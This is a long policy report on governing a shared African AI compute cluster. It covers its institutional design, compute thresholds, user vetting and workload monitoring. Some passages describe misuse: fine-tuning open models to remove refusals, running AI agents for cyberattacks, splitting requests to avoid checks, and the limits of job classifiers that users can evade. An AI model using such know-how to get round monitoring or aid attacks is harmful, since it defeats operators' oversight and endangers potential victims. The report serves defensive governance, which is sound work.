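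The plan follows CERN in giving member states final control, setting a clear mission and funding a central site well enough to attract good researchers. It takes much of the rest from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet. Directors would defend their ideas before outside experts for three months, then have wide freedom to run programmes of five to seven years. Under the plan, it would be enough for a tenth of the programmes to succeed. Merit review at a telescope is very different, because the committee tries to avoid giving time to projects that will fail.

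The plan also has two security tiers, which CERN has little need for. Programmes in the lower tier would mostly work openly with universities and companies across Europe. The upper tier would cover work that could be misused, such as AI for cybersecurity, and in-house teams at a secure site would do almost all of it. The institution would publish ordinary finished models, license riskier ones to approved companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could send questions but not copy the weights. A university cluster could adopt the same three options, although the last requires somebody to run a service around the clock.

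Abecassis and colleagues followed in November 2025 with their multinational blueprint, whose 29 contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argue that mid-sized economies must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and being weakened by falling behind without it. By their count, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Under the blueprint, partner countries would pool chips, researchers and data to train their own advanced models. The blueprint cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the closer match in one respect, because it has to sell what it makes.

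The blueprint's timetable already looks too hopeful. It forecast five European gigafactories, each with over 100,000 chips, by 2027. The EU opened its call for proposals, for seven sites, only at the end of July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). It is hard to see how anyone could choose, finance, build and power several of them by the end of 2027.

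On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory based on open science. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), reports €800 million from private partners over five years and says the participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, or about three quarters of the 15,000 that one recent estimate gives for all of Africa. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

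Even this is small next to the 2025 plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, which involves at least €10 billion a year. The laboratory's initial funding of just over €1 billion comes to about €0.2 billion a year, and the GPU-hours would add another €0.2 billion if they are not already counted in that funding and are worth €2 each. The laboratory aims partly to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, yet one of its founding partners is AMD, an American chipmaker. The pledge of GPU-hours also needs to specify the generation of chip, or a government could meet its obligation in 2031 with hours on machines it bought in 2026.

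### A laboratory or inspectors?

Some supporters of AI regulation think a joint laboratory is the wrong institution to build. They would rather copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that the world lacks enforcement more than research. A new public laboratory would begin behind the leading companies and have no power to stop them from taking risks. It would make a large difference only if the companies joined it and stopped competing, which seems unlikely. These supporters therefore think governments should first agree on what nobody may build, and then create a body that can verify compliance.

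One reply is that governments can combine joint development with inspection. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit organisation, proposed a single joint facility for the largest training runs, with an international agency supervising the release of its models. Under this proposal, only countries that accepted checks on their computing could import large numbers of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also combines inspection with joint development, in this case by the United States and its allies. Combining them answers the complaint that a laboratory has no power over others, but it requires negotiating two difficult agreements.

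Another reply is that somebody has to develop the methods inspectors use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988, so that each could check the other's compliance with a 1974 treaty. Brundage sees a similar need for ways for sceptical outsiders to confirm that an AI system is safe without exposing it to theft. The 1988 experiment is good evidence that even enemies can develop checks together, but weaker evidence for a joint AI laboratory, because the two governments did it without sharing a weapons laboratory or a physics institute.

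For the most advanced AI, the supporters of inspection seem to have the better case. A laboratory that trains strong models without any limits on other developers could add to the competition. The objection matters less to African planners, since nobody expects a university in Cape Town to compete with OpenAI. But it does expose a gap in the CERN model they are copying, because CERN's treaty lets states build a machine together but was not designed to detect a user who secretly does something dangerous. A shared cluster needs another way to detect such users.

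### What a thousand chips can train

How much checking a cluster needs depends partly on what it can train. An Nvidia H100 or H200 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in AI training, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% efficiency, 1,000 of these chips would perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) would then reach about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and reaching 10²⁵ would take about 289 days.

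The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report incidents. The European Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in this category. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can produce text, images or video usually counts as general-purpose once its training passes 10²³ operations, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. An African university could come under these rules if it put a model on the European market.

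| Job or threshold | Operations | Time on all 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune a 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 33 hours |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 2.9 days |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| Train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 years |
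| Train xAI's Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |

A cluster of this size therefore could not secretly train a rival to the leading models. Grok 4 is more than a year old, and developers have since released stronger models, mostly without publishing how much computing they used. Even the new European laboratory, with its 100 million GPU-hours, could perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year at the same speed, less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

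The margin below the EU threshold is much narrower, and newer chips reduce it. A thousand of Nvidia's B200s, each about 2.25 times as fast, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 129 days. Such a run would still be hard to hide on a shared cluster, because it would take every chip for four months and other users would complain. Better training methods also make a given number of operations produce more capability each year. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the leading models while spending less.

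### Harm from smaller jobs

Training thresholds barely apply to someone who starts with a finished model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and fine-tuning it takes less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Under the EU's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using at least a third as much computing as the original training, which is far more than the cluster can do in ten minutes.

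Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests as easily as it can teach the model isiZulu. A company that offers a closed model can monitor for misuse and cut off the customer responsible. When someone runs an open model on a university cluster, the model's developer doesn't know how it is being used, so only the cluster's operators are in a position to notice misuse.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall. They reported that some closed models had apparently passed the thresholds at which their developers apply strong security. If the lag has held, the best open models of late 2026 are about as capable as those closed models. Governments might block publication of the most dangerous open models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect,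 but they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

Cyberattacks show why merely running a model can matter. An attacker gives a model a target and lets it work as an agent, sending commands and using each reply to choose the next until it finds a weakness. Generating one token takes about two operations for each parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If chips achieve only 10% of their top speed at this work, a server with eight GPUs produces nearly 1,000 tokens a second, enough for about 20 agents at 50 tokens a second each. Running eight GPUs for a year uses 70,080 GPU-hours, the share of open time available to each non-contributing institution in the earlier example, so even the smallest allocation on the cluster could run about 20 attacking agents continuously for a year.

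The United States has begun to define this kind of risk by what a model can do. Under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency will set a classified threshold for cyber capability and share it with AI developers. A capability threshold makes more sense than counting training operations, but this one is little help to a university in Africa, which presumably won't be told what it is.

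In biology and chemistry, dangerous work may need even less computing and no language model. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an experiment in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, it found about 40,000 candidates. Some were known poisons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. Many of these predictions may have been wrong, and making the chemicals would still have taken materials, skill and a laboratory, but no limit on the size of computing jobs would have caught the search.

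How much a shared cluster adds to these dangers depends on what a wrongdoer could get elsewhere. Fine-tuning the large Llama model takes about 170 GPU-hours, or about $340 at $2 an hour, so a criminal whom the university turned away could rent a server instead. Running 20 agents for a year would cost about $140,000, a serious expense for most criminals, and using all 1,000 chips for 90 days would cost over $4 million. Free hours therefore help an attacker more as the allocation grows. The university still has its own reason to care about small jobs, because victims would trace an attack to its network and might block everyone on it.

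### What to copy and what to add

African owners can copy the megaprojects' rules on votes, guaranteed shares, merit review and credit for contributions, because these deal with disagreements among owners and between scientists, which are much the same for a telescope and a cluster. Rules about withdrawal and entry fees need shorter periods, and automatic publication needs a check for dangerous models. The megaprojects' premise about misuse doesn't hold for a cluster, and adjusting an old rule won't fix that, so the owners need controls that a telescope never had.

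Checks on users should grow with the number of hours they request, since a large allocation gives an attacker the most extra help. Checks based on size alone would miss the search for toxic molecules, so applicants should also have to declare work on pathogens, poisons or breaking into computers, however small the job. The two security tiers that Petropoulos and colleagues propose are a sensible basis for these checks. A cluster with four engineers could hardly run the upper tier, which needs a secure site and staff to guard it. In its first years it would do better to refuse upper-tier work and refer the researchers to a facility that can handle it.

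Declarations help only with users who are honest or who lie carelessly. Operators also need records of which jobs ran and the authority to stop a job at once. An SKA committee can wait until the next yearly cycle to deal with a team that broke the rules. But if 20 AI agents on the cluster start attacking a hospital, the engineer on duty has to be able to shut them down without waiting for a committee's approval.

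## Checking who the users are

An engineer who shuts down 20 attacking agents needs to know whose account to close and whom to call. To vet users, staff confirm each person's identity, confirm that a university or company employs or teaches them, ask what the computing is for, compare names with sanctions lists, and repeat the checks at intervals. A user who passes one check can still fail another. A professor whose identity and job have been confirmed can lie about a project, and an honest student can graduate and keep a working account for years.

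### What telescopes and physics grids already check

The SKA's access rules require every scientist named on an application to have a registered account and to keep their employer and contact details up to date, according to Chrysostomou and colleagues. The Observatory needs the employer mainly to credit telescope time to the right country, so an out-of-date account does little harm. In the SKA's regional data centres, Bolton and colleagues make the project's leader responsible for how the team uses its computing. An AI cluster could copy that rule unchanged, since a professor can monitor five students much more easily than four engineers can monitor 300 users.

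The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) is a closer model. It links about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries to process data from CERN's collider, so its users run programs on machines whose owners have never met them. Users join through a "virtual organisation", usually the collaboration behind one experiment, and a manager there decides who gets in. Under *VO Membership Management*, a draft policy from EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, the manager records and checks each member's name, employer and email address, and has the member accept the rules of use. Membership lapses unless the manager and the member renew it at least every 12 months. If each renewal took ten minutes, a cluster with 300 users would need about 50 hours of staff time a year for renewals.

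The draft also lets a manager register a robot, meaning an unattended program that acts for the collaboration, but only if a person takes continuing responsibility for it. EGI wrote this rule with simple automated scripts in mind, but it would also suit AI agents well, since a named person would always be responsible for an agent that submits its own jobs.

EGI (2020) sets the same conditions of use for everyone, whichever machines they work on. These conditions allow operators to suspend an account without notice and to report a violation to the user's home institution or the police.

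These physicists rarely have to explain what they want the computers for, because their membership in an experiment mostly makes that clear. Staff at a general AI cluster couldn't infer the purpose from membership, so they would have to ask about each project.

### Federated login and how far to trust it

When a researcher in Accra uses federated login to sign in to a cluster in Cape Town, the cluster sends her to her own university's login page. The university checks her password and returns a signed message that identifies her and may include whether she is a student or a member of staff. The cluster never receives her password, and its operators don't need to keep a copy of her passport, which could be stolen. But they do need to know how carefully the university checked her identity when it gave her the account.

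REFEDS, an international group of the organisations that run these logins, has a common scale for this. REFEDS (2023) defines three levels of identity assurance, and an AI cluster could tie each one to a size of allocation:

| Level | What the university has checked | Possible use on an AI cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The person controls an email address or other contact; the name is whatever they gave | Online courses |
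| Medium | A valid identity document that looks genuine and appears to belong to the person | Small allocations |
| High | The same, plus the document's security features and a trusted outside source | Large allocations and sensitive projects |

REFEDS combines these levels with other requirements into two profiles. Cappuccino, for low-risk research, requires the medium level, and Espresso, for services that need a verified identity, requires the high level. A university can also report that it trusts an account enough for its own critical systems, such as payroll or student records. This is weaker evidence, since a university may be careless with those systems, but it is easy to provide and would let more African institutions take part early on.

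Proof of affiliation goes out of date. Under the REFEDS scale, a university can promise to update its login system within 31 days, or within one working day, of a change in its own records. But universities differ on when they stop counting someone as a student. If a student graduates in June and the university keeps the status open until December, the operators of a cluster that relies on the 31-day promise might not learn of the change until January. Universities can also leave affiliation out of the information they send at login. Cluster operators should require it, and should still ask project leaders once or twice a year who has left.

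African planners should be wary of copying the physics grid's policies. WLCG's *Security Contacts* lists a membership policy last updated in July 2010 and conditions of use from October 2016, and in a presentation, WLCG's security staff described some of the grid's policies as "probably outdated" (WLCG, 2025). *AARC Policy Development Kit Revision* (Groep, Atherton and colleagues, 2026) is newer and has separate guidance for the institutions that issue logins, the communities that manage members and the sites that run machines.

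### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity. Microsoft and several researchers had suggested something similar for AI before Egan and Heim (2023) worked the idea out in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require companies that rent out very large amounts of AI compute to identify the customers. They saw this as having one big advantage over chip export controls, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, while a seller cannot take back a chip once it is abroad.

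The scheme would apply to customers using at least roughly as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The cloud company would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors and of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The company would check these against government registers and sanctions lists, ask for a general description of the purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. It could see who was approaching the threshold using just the chip-hours it already counts for billing. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

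The scheme suits a company with a few enormous customers, and almost none of it would apply to an African university cluster with hundreds of small ones. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy all 1,000 GPUs of the cluster in the earlier example for about 19 months. Egan and Heim accept that their threshold would miss smaller models that could help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and they leave those to other safeguards.

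Users could still avoid checks by splitting their requests, as bank customers learned to do to avoid reports on transactions above 10,000 dollars. If a cluster checked only requests above 5,000 GPU-hours, ten students in one laboratory could ask for 4,500 each and together get 45,000. Staff would have to add up requests by project leader as well as by person.

Checking what users plan to do is harder than checking who they are. Egan and Heim concede that a cloud company can collect statements about customers' plans but may struggle to verify them. Cloud companies sell privacy, and some systems make it technically impossible for the operator to see a customer's data. Checking is easier at a shared academic cluster, because applicants already describe their projects for merit review. An applicant can still write a false description to win GPU-hours, but a reviewer who knows the field will at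 least have read it.

### What became law

In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The aim was to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who train powerful models.

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from that January, combined the two. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it had three main parts. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes. The Commerce Department could restrict or ban access for particular foreigners or countries. And the companies would have to report foreigners they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule's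 coverage of resellers mattered for Africa because a firm in Nairobi that resold American cloud time would have had to identify its customers to an American standard.

The comments were mixed. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University, called customer identification an important step. They advised the government to wait to require reports on AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules, presumably because customers could otherwise move to providers elsewhere.

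The rule seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but not his own 2021 order. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the draft as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign of a final version since. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

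The duty that did take effect came through the November 2026 export rule, which gives data centres with advanced American chips a reason to find out where their larger customers are based. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks as a result. This is a narrow kind of know-your-customer check, since it covers companies rather than individuals and a criminal gang registered in London would not trigger it. No American law sets out how a university in Cape Town should vet a student, so the owners of an African cluster will have to write most of their own rules.

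### Europe, Britain and the United States

Public AI computing schemes elsewhere vet their users mainly by where they work. EuroHPC first checks the applicant's institution or company, which must be in an eligible country, and then reviews the project. Its fastest route takes two working days, which is enough time to check a company register but hardly enough to investigate anyone.

On Britain's AI Research Resource, whose main machine is the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, a project leader applies through a British organisation and then invites the other members. They sign in with their home institution's credentials through MyAccessID, a European login service that LUMI in Finland also uses. The project leader and the universities therefore do much of the vetting, as in the physics grid.

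The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 for researchers at American institutions. At first, small companies could apply only if they held a federal grant, which meant another agency had already checked them. NAIRR pools machines from many owners, and some add their own checks. The Department of Energy's laboratories, for example, ask users for their citizenship and review foreign nationals separately. Users who fill out a common application may therefore still face different checks. Nigeria's proposed pool would have the same problem if each government insisted on its own list of unwelcome users.

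All three rely heavily on institutions that other public bodies already know. This works well where nearly every researcher belongs to such an institution, but it would exclude more people in Africa, where some of the most active AI groups are start-ups and volunteer networks.

### How many flagged applicants are innocent

Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts on an African cluster and 10 of them are malicious. A screening check that catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 200 legitimate applicants and only 9 or 10 malicious ones.

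| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The check flags about 209 people, and about 200 of them are innocent, so a flagged applicant has less than a 5% chance of being malicious. Innocent applicants are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the malicious applicants do. If staff rejected everyone flagged, they would turn away 21 honest researchers for each malicious one.

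A flag should therefore lead to a further check rather than a refusal. Suppose a staff member spends 20 minutes on each flagged applicant, calling the applicant and a supervisor or business reference. That takes about 70 hours, or two weeks of one person's time, while calling all 10,000 applicants would take over 3,300 hours. If the calls identify 90% of the remaining malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the innocent ones, the cluster refuses eight or nine malicious people and ten innocent ones. Ten wrongful refusals are still enough to justify an appeals process.

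A second check helps only if it uses new information. If the first check wrongly flagged someone because their name resembles one on a sanctions list, rechecking the name alone will repeat the mistake. Their date of birth would probably resolve the question quickly.

Nobody knows how many malicious people would apply to such a cluster. If 1 in 100 applicants were malicious instead of 1 in 1,000, about a third of those flagged would be malicious. At 1 in 1,000, the African Compute Initiative's 300 users would include 0.3 malicious people on average, and the check would flag six innocent users, few enough for even a small team to call.

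It would be better to make everyone wait, and to finish the calls within a week, than to let flagged applicants start with a small allocation. Even a small allocation is enough to fine-tune a model, which may be all a malicious user needs.

### A start-up, a student, a sanctioned country and a stolen account

Three graduates in Lagos start a company to build a Yoruba speech tool. No university can vouch for them, so the bank-style checks that Egan and Heim propose are more useful than federated login. Staff can look the company up in the national register, ask who owns a quarter or more of it, and see the founders' identity documents on a video call. African start-ups often register a holding company in Delaware to attract investors, so staff should ask about both the legal owner and the people doing the work, who may be in different countries. A fraudster can also register a company cheaply,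 so a reference from a customer or investor would help, as would starting with a few hundred GPU-hours and allowing more after a first report.

A student may have the opposite problem of attending a real university that has no federated login. The University of Cape Town plans for researchers at partner institutions to use their home credentials, which would leave this student out. Under the REFEDS criteria, somebody who has already passed the high-level check can vouch for another person directly. EGI's *Policy on Acceptable Authentication Assurance* similarly allows careful registration by the research community to make up for a weaker login. Cluster staff could give the student a guest account after a video call and a message from a supervisor whose identity they have already confirmed. If the supervisor has no federated login either, staff could check a whole department's documents at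 a training workshop. No university system will report when a guest leaves, so the supervisor should have to renew the account every three months.

A researcher from a "sanctioned country" may not be under sanctions. Some lists name individual people, others name institutions, and the American arms-embargo list names whole countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. The American chip rule depends on where an organisation is based, so it gives no reason to refuse a Congolese doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. Even a project led from Kinshasa would use very little of the American threshold.

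If an applicant's own name is on a United Nations sanctions list, the cluster should hold the application and take legal advice, because UN members have to enforce those lists. Staff must first confirm that the applicant is the person listed. The name Mohammed has many spellings in Latin letters, so a loose search of the lists will flag many innocent people from Sudan, Somalia or northern Nigeria, while a strict search will miss real matches. Even if the average error rate is 2%, the rate for these applicants could be much higher. The lists are public, so the cluster's staff can search them without giving a foreign company the names of everyone who applies.

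The earlier checks don't stop someone from using an account stolen from a real student with a real project. The REFEDS levels describe how well a university checked the account's owner, and REFEDS treats login strength separately. It advises services that need high assurance to also require a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, which would stop many thieves who have only a password.

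If a thief gets into an account anyway, EGI's draft policy calls for suspending it once there is reasonable evidence that someone has misused it, "with or without the user's consent". A membership template from GÉANT, the European research network organisation, has nearly the same wording and requires managers to act on requests without delay. Suspending the account before investigating seems right, because an honest student loses a day or two of work, while an attack could do far more damage. Staff then have to reach the owner. EGI's draft makes a phone number optional, but cluster staff should require one, since a thief with the student's password may also be reading the student's email.

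### Nationality or purpose

An administrator with little time may prefer to screen users by nationality, because a passport is easier to check than an applicant's intentions. Governments may also press for this, since a state that pays for a tenth of a cluster could object to a hostile neighbour's citizens using it.

But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants come from countries on some list, and that they are twice as likely as the others to be malicious, which is a generous assumption. About one of the 10 malicious applicants would then come from a listed country. Refusing all 500 would stop that one person, turn away 499 innocent people and miss the other nine. The ordinary check in the earlier example flagged fewer than half as many people and caught nine or ten. A determined attacker could also recruit someone with a passport from an unlisted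 country, or steal an account.

Such a rule would be especially harmful on a cluster meant for the whole continent. Scientists in Eritrea or the Central African Republic have few other ways to get GPUs, and they did not choose their governments' foreign policy. African owners could follow CERN's approach to Russia by screening institutions where the law requires it, and screening individuals by nationality only where a specific law leaves no alternative.

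Screening by purpose addresses the actual danger, but it depends on what applicants say. Staff can check whether the parts of an application are consistent. A student who wants to fine-tune a small model for Hausa needs about three GPU-hours, so a request for 20,000 needs an explanation. An applicant who proposes to search for toxic molecules should have a supervisor in chemistry or medicine and a laboratory that knows about the project. These checks will sometimes embarrass an honest beginner who misjudged the hours, and they favour people who write good applications. Staff can reduce both problems by asking for a correction instead of treating every inconsistency as suspicious.

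A skilled liar will still pass the check, but the written purpose remains useful because it commits the user to a description of the work. If the application describes a few hours of training for a clinic's speech tool and the account then uses eight GPUs every night for a month, staff have a reason to ask what is running.

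## Watching what runs on the machines

When an account approved for a clinic's speech tool starts using eight GPUs every night, staff can check the cluster's existing records before they contact anyone. Workload monitoring ranges from recording how many GPU-hours each user consumed to reading a researcher's code and data. More intrusive monitoring catches more misuse, but it also exposes more about honest researchers, who make up nearly all the users.

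*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for giving this work to whoever runs the machines. It argued that companies renting out AI compute could keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers told regulators, and cut off rule-breakers. Interviews with six commercial providers suggested that the companies already collected much of the data they would need. Like Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, the proposal was for very large customers, in this case those with tens of thousands of chips. But the operators of a university cluster hold the same kinds of records, so much of the technical analysis still applies.

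### Usage records

A cluster's job scheduler has to track usage to divide the machine among its users. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on academic clusters, can record each job's user, project, number of GPUs, and start and end times. Heim and colleagues judge that such records would be very hard or impossible for customers to alter, because the provider creates them.

These records are most useful when staff compare them with the approved application. Suppose the speech project asked for 2,000 GPU-hours over a year, for short fine-tuning runs:

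| | Approved | First 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU-hours | 2,000 a year, or about 164 in 30 days | 8 × 8 × 30 = 1,920 |
| GPUs per job | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| Length of a job | 1 to 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Time of day | Mostly working hours | Every night |

The project is still within its yearly total, so a cap on hours would not have stopped it. A weekly check for projects running at more than three times their expected pace would have flagged it after seven nights, when it had used 448 GPU-hours instead of about 38. Researchers often work in bursts before a deadline, so the flag should prompt a message to the project leader rather than a suspension. The team may have found more recordings to train on, a faulty program may be restarting itself, or somebody may have stolen the account.

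Usage records also show roughly how much computation a project could have done. Heim and colleagues' "compute accounting" estimates this by multiplying the chips' top speed by the hours used and an assumed efficiency. At 40% efficiency, 1,920 GPU-hours on H200s allow about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 6% of what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The project could not have trained such a model from scratch in those hours, but it could have fine-tuned one several hundred times.

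Researchers give up a little privacy at this level. The records show when people work and who shares a project with whom. A rival in the same department who saw a team's usage triple could guess that a paper was coming. Job names can also reveal what a team is working on, because many researchers name their jobs after the disease or language they are studying.

### Power and network traffic

GPUs report their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and operators collect these readings to find faults. A low power draw during a job usually means someone has reserved chips and left them idle. A high draw on a server where the scheduler lists no job is more worrying, because it may mean an intruder is using the machine.

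A job's power use reveals little about its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or other heavy computing without further signals. This is an advantage for researchers worried about privacy.

Network records list which server contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent, but they need not include the content. A typical training job fetches its data and then communicates mostly inside the cluster, so a job that contacts thousands of outside addresses stands out. It could be looking for weaknesses in other people's computers or collecting web pages in Amharic for a language model, and staff would have to ask which. Network records reveal more about a researcher than power records do, since the addresses may identify a partner hospital or a company that has not announced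 its involvement.

### The 2020 break-ins

In May 2020, intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The operators of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, shut users out on 11 May and took more than a week to reopen it. Centres in Stuttgart, Karlsruhe and Jülich also shut users out.

EGI's security team reported that the intruders moved from site to site with stolen credentials for SSH, the program most researchers use to log in remotely. Many scientists had accounts at several centres, so a break-in at one could give the intruders a way into another. At least one group used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by running calculations.

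The operators mostly responded by making logins harder to steal. In Edinburgh they cancelled every existing password and SSH key, then required users to log in with both a new password and a new key. Some German centres added one-time codes or accepted a key only from network addresses that the user had registered. An African cluster can require all these protections from its first day.

Insiders mine cryptocurrency too. *SIREN* (2025), a paper on identifying the software that supercomputers run, cites a 2018 press report about Russian nuclear engineers caught mining on their laboratory's machine. Mining is probably the most likely misuse of a university cluster, because it turns free computing directly into money. It is also one of the easier misuses to notice, since a mining program tends to keep chips busy for as long as it can and produces no research.

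### Classifying jobs automatically

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to put new cases into categories. If one could recognise kinds of jobs from their sensor readings, staff could check, without opening any files, whether a project was doing the type of work it had declared.

Much of this research uses data from the MIT Supercloud, a cluster with 448 GPUs. Its researchers ran 3,430 jobs with known neural networks and recorded seven readings from each GPU, including how busy it was, its memory use, temperature and power. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several classifiers could use about a minute of these readings to identify which of 26 kinds of network was running. The best was a random forest, in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer. It was right 93% of the time when given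 a minute of readings from the middle of a job. With readings from the first minute, no method did better than about 83%, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

The 93% may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy. Jobs that ran on several GPUs produced several recordings, and the researchers appear to have split the data by recording rather than by job. The classifier may therefore have been tested partly on jobs it had been trained on, using recordings from other GPUs.

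The dataset has a more serious limit. Every labelled job was a neural network, so the classifiers learned to tell one kind of AI from another, not AI from other computing. Ansari cites a later result of 95% on MIT Supercloud data as evidence that classifiers can pick out AI training from other computing, but Heim and colleagues describe that result as telling apart ten types of AI model.

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published better evidence in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models, during both training and inference, and 25 other conditions, including other kinds of computing and an idle chip. Their random forest classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for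 language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right about 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks.

The experiment used a single chip running one task in a loop. A shared cluster has several generations of GPU and jobs that switch between tasks, so its operators should expect lower accuracy until they have tested a classifier on their own machines. Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside with a special sensor because they were designing checks for an inspector who does not trust the operator. A university checking its own users can rely on the chips' built-in readings instead. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used such readings, taken once a second, to reliably detect language-model training when nobody was trying to hide it. Users can sometimes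 evade monitoring, so a normal reading does not prove that a job is harmless.

Even a perfect classifier would not resolve the main safety question, which is whether a model is being built for harmful use. Fine-tuning a model to write scam messages and fine-tuning it to answer patients' questions in isiZulu produce much the same pattern of power and memory use. Classification can reveal that a project approved for training is running a model around the clock instead, or that an "AI" project is not doing AI at all. It also exposes some of a team's methods, such as the type of network it has chosen, which may be the new idea in its next paper.

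### Reading code and data

Staff who open a job's files can see which model it uses, what text it trains on and what the program does with the result. Inspecting the files is the only method available today that could reliably distinguish the scam writer from the health assistant. Staff still need judgment, because a team building a scam filter also needs thousands of example scam messages.

Inspection also exposes everything the researcher has. Heim and colleagues reject routine access to customers' code and data, noting that commercial providers look only with permission, to keep the system working, or when the law compels them. A university could also allow inspection when somebody has written down a specific suspicion. Two members of staff could then look together, record which files they opened, and tell the researcher afterwards unless that would endanger an investigation. They would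 also need permission before opening health data, because the conditions on a dataset may let only named researchers open it.

In a less intrusive form of inspection, software computes a short fingerprint of each program that runs and checks it against a list of fingerprints of known mining and attack tools. Staff see only the matches. The method recognises only programs already on the list, so it is better at catching careless miners than new kinds of misuse.

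### Proofs from the hardware

Some engineers hope that chips will eventually prove facts about a job without revealing the rest of it. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rated each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings come from published work rather than new tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari took the more cautious view. These are the ones closest to a shared cluster's needs:

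| Mechanism | What it would establish | Rating in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's usage records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Classification of jobs | The type of work | Deployable now where users cooperate |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research and development |
| Attestation of a job | Which program ran, or which data it used | Needs research and development |
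| Proof of training | That a particular process produced a model | Needs research and development |

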